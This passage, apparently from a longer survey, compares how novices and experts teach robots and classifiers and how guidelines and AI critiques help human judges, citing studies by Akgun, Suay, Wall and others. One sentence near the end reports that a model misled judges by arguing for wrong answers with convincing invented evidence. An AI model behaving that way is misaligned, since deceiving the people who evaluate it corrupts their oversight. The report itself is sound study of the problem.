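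What trainers see can also change how they demonstrate. In the experiment by Yamaguchi and colleagues, one way of displaying the robot's hand produced the best novice-trained robots with one kind of input and the worst with another. Designers therefore need to test a display together with the learner that will use the data.

### Asking for something easier

A designer can also change what trainers have to provide. In *Trajectories and Keyframes for Kinesthetic Teaching* (Akgun, Cakmak and colleagues, 2012), 34 students without robotics experience taught a humanoid robot by moving its arm. The robot either copied the whole movement from a continuous recording or recorded only the positions the trainer chose, called keyframes, and worked out a smooth path between them. Keyframes should suit novices because the robot never records the jitter and pauses between positions.

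The tasks included stacking a block and closing a box. In two further conditions, 22 of the students could edit individual keyframes, starting from either their own demonstration or a ready-made one that narrowly failed.

| Method | Participants | Full success | Partial success | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous movement | 34 | 16 | 9 | 9 |
| Keyframes | 34 | 9 | 14 | 11 |
| Editing their own keyframes | 22 | 10 | 4 | 8 |
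| Editing a ready-made demonstration | 22 | 14 | 6 | 2 |

Plain keyframes did worse on these tasks, though the difference could be due to chance. People often forgot to record positions that would take the arm around an obstacle, so the robot went straight through it. Seventeen people also barely practiced moving the arm before recording keyframes, compared with four before recording continuous movement.

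For gestures such as a salute, two animation experts rated the keyframe versions higher on average, and the difference was significant for closeness to perfection. A gesture has no obstacle to avoid, and smoothness matters more. Keyframes therefore removed novices' unsteady movement, but they also led novices to forget information the robot needed.

Correcting the ready-made demonstration had the highest success rate. It gave participants a reasonable set of positions to start from, so they only had to notice what was wrong. But everyone used this method last, after practicing with the others. No experts took part as trainers, so the experiment does not show how close the students came to expert results.

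Suay (2016) reports a study, conducted with Toris and Chernova, that includes a rough expert baseline. Thirty-one people taught a humanoid robot to clear small moving toys off a table, spending ten minutes with each of three learning methods. The robot had to learn when to pick up a toy, when to sweep one toward itself and when to wait.

- In interactive reinforcement learning, people rewarded or punished each action and could narrow the robot's next choice.
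- In behavior networks, they moved the robot's arms through the task, and it inferred which conditions had to hold before each action.
- In confidence-based autonomy, the robot asked what to do when it was unsure, and people could correct its choices.

People taught the robot to pick up and sweep most accurately with confidence-based autonomy, which generalizes from each answer to nearby toy positions. Interactive reinforcement learning best matched how people naturally teach, but it learned too slowly because it divided the camera's view into 100 cells and learned about one cell at a time. After ten minutes, even the best participant's robot had learned the right action for only about 22% of positions.

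None of the novices could teach the robot to sweep using behavior networks. The method assumes that the trainer controls the order of events, but a toy that came into view could satisfy a condition by accident, and the robot then learned a false connection. A roboticist who understood this kept the toys under control and taught the task in two demonstrations. Suay and colleagues could teach the task themselves with any of the three methods within ten minutes. They had built the setup and do not report their own scores, but the contrast suggests that a method designed around expert habits can fail completely with novices.

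Participants also judged poorly how well their robots had learned. The correlation between perceived and actual learning was 0.16 for interactive reinforcement learning, 0.39 for confidence-based autonomy and −0.35 for behavior networks. The negative correlation is probably due to the scoring. Waiting was correct for 77% of positions, so a robot that never moved scored well but disappointed its trainer.

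Letting trainers narrow the robot's choices may help novices more than experts. Sophie's trainers had tried to use ordinary rewards to point her toward the next object. Interactive reinforcement learning gives trainers a separate signal for such hints. Suay cites earlier work in which this signal reduced the number of attempts needed by 30% with expert teachers and 49% with non-experts. In Suay's own trials, with Suay as the only trainer, it cut the average training time on the larger version of a sorting task from 55 minutes to 31.

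### Helping people judge text

People who choose between two answers may lack a clear standard, enough time or knowledge of the subject. Written guidelines supply a standard and can settle questions such as whether a list is better than a paragraph. Length and format caused more of the disagreements in MultiPref than errors did.

Guidelines can make judges agree more often without making them more accurate. Two judges who are each right 70% of the time, with independent errors, agree on 58% of pairs. Suppose both then follow a guideline to choose the answer that cites more sources, and that answer is better 70% of the time. They will agree on every pair but still be right only 70% of the time. Collecting more votes will no longer help, because every judge will make the same mistakes.

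Rater training has a similar problem when it is judged only by agreement with the trainers. In the summary project by Stiennon and colleagues, labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, partly because they were trained and partly because those who agreed too rarely were dismissed. Testing the same labelers before and after training, on new pairs with independently checked answers, would separate the effect of training from the effect of dismissals.

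Guidance can also make the work feel easier without clearly improving the result. For *Using Expert Patterns in Assisted Interactive Machine Learning*, Wall, Ghorashi and Ramos (2019) watched six experienced users build text classifiers and turned their habits into on-screen tips, such as when to look for articles the model was unsure about. Then 24 novices and three other experts each spent 45 minutes teaching a program to find articles about travel. Half the novices received the tips.

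The researchers scored each program by F1, which combines the share of the articles it picked that were right with the share of the right articles it found, on a scale from 0 to 1. The median was 0.29 for experts, 0.24 for novices with tips and 0.22 for novices without. The tips had no significant effect (p = 0.34). Novices with tips rated the task as less mentally demanding (a median of 3.5 out of 7, compared with 5), but this difference was not significant either, and both groups felt equally successful. Wall and colleagues describe the novices' programs as comparable to the experts', but with only three experts and low scores in every group, a large gap could easily have gone undetected.

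An AI-written critique helps in a different way, by pointing to a possible mistake so that the judge has to check only one claim instead of searching the whole answer. Suppose 30% of answers contain a serious error, and a judge working alone catches 30% of those and never rejects a good answer. The judge then judges 79% of all answers correctly. Now suppose an AI critic objects to 80% of the bad answers and 20% of the good ones.

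| How the judge uses the critique | Answers judged correctly |
|---|---|
| Ignores it | 79% |
| Believes every objection and nothing else | 80% |
| Checks each objection and accepts only the valid ones | 94% |

A judge who believes every objection gains almost nothing, because they reject nearly as many good answers as the extra errors they catch. They may still feel more certain, because they have a specific reason for each rejection. Most of the benefit goes to people who can tell a valid objection from one that only sounds valid. Sometimes a layperson can do this with a calculator or by looking at the source, but an objection about a drug interaction may need a pharmacist. The judges in the experiment by Wen and colleagues accepted more wrong answers when the model argued for them with convincing invented evidence, and a critique could mislead people in the same way.

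### How far practice goes

Practice quickly reduces the part of the gap that comes from unfamiliar controls. In the study by Scott and colleagues, drone pilots who played more than three hours of video games a week finished the course in about 24 seconds on their second flight, compared with 33 for the rest. By the third flight, the two groups' times had converged. People can also learn what a particular learner needs, either in minutes from good instructions or over a few hours of varied practice, though they may need reminders to keep applying what they learned.

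Subject knowledge takes much longer to acquire, and most of these experiments did not require it. Anyone can see whether a robot has stacked a block. Even in the travel experiment, participants could ask the researchers whether an article belonged in the category. Wall and colleagues still concluded that a model is only as good as the knowledge its teacher puts into it, whatever order the teacher works in. Someone who labels a thousand answers about medication doses will get faster at using the interface, but won't learn more about which doses are safe unless someone reliably corrects their mistakes.
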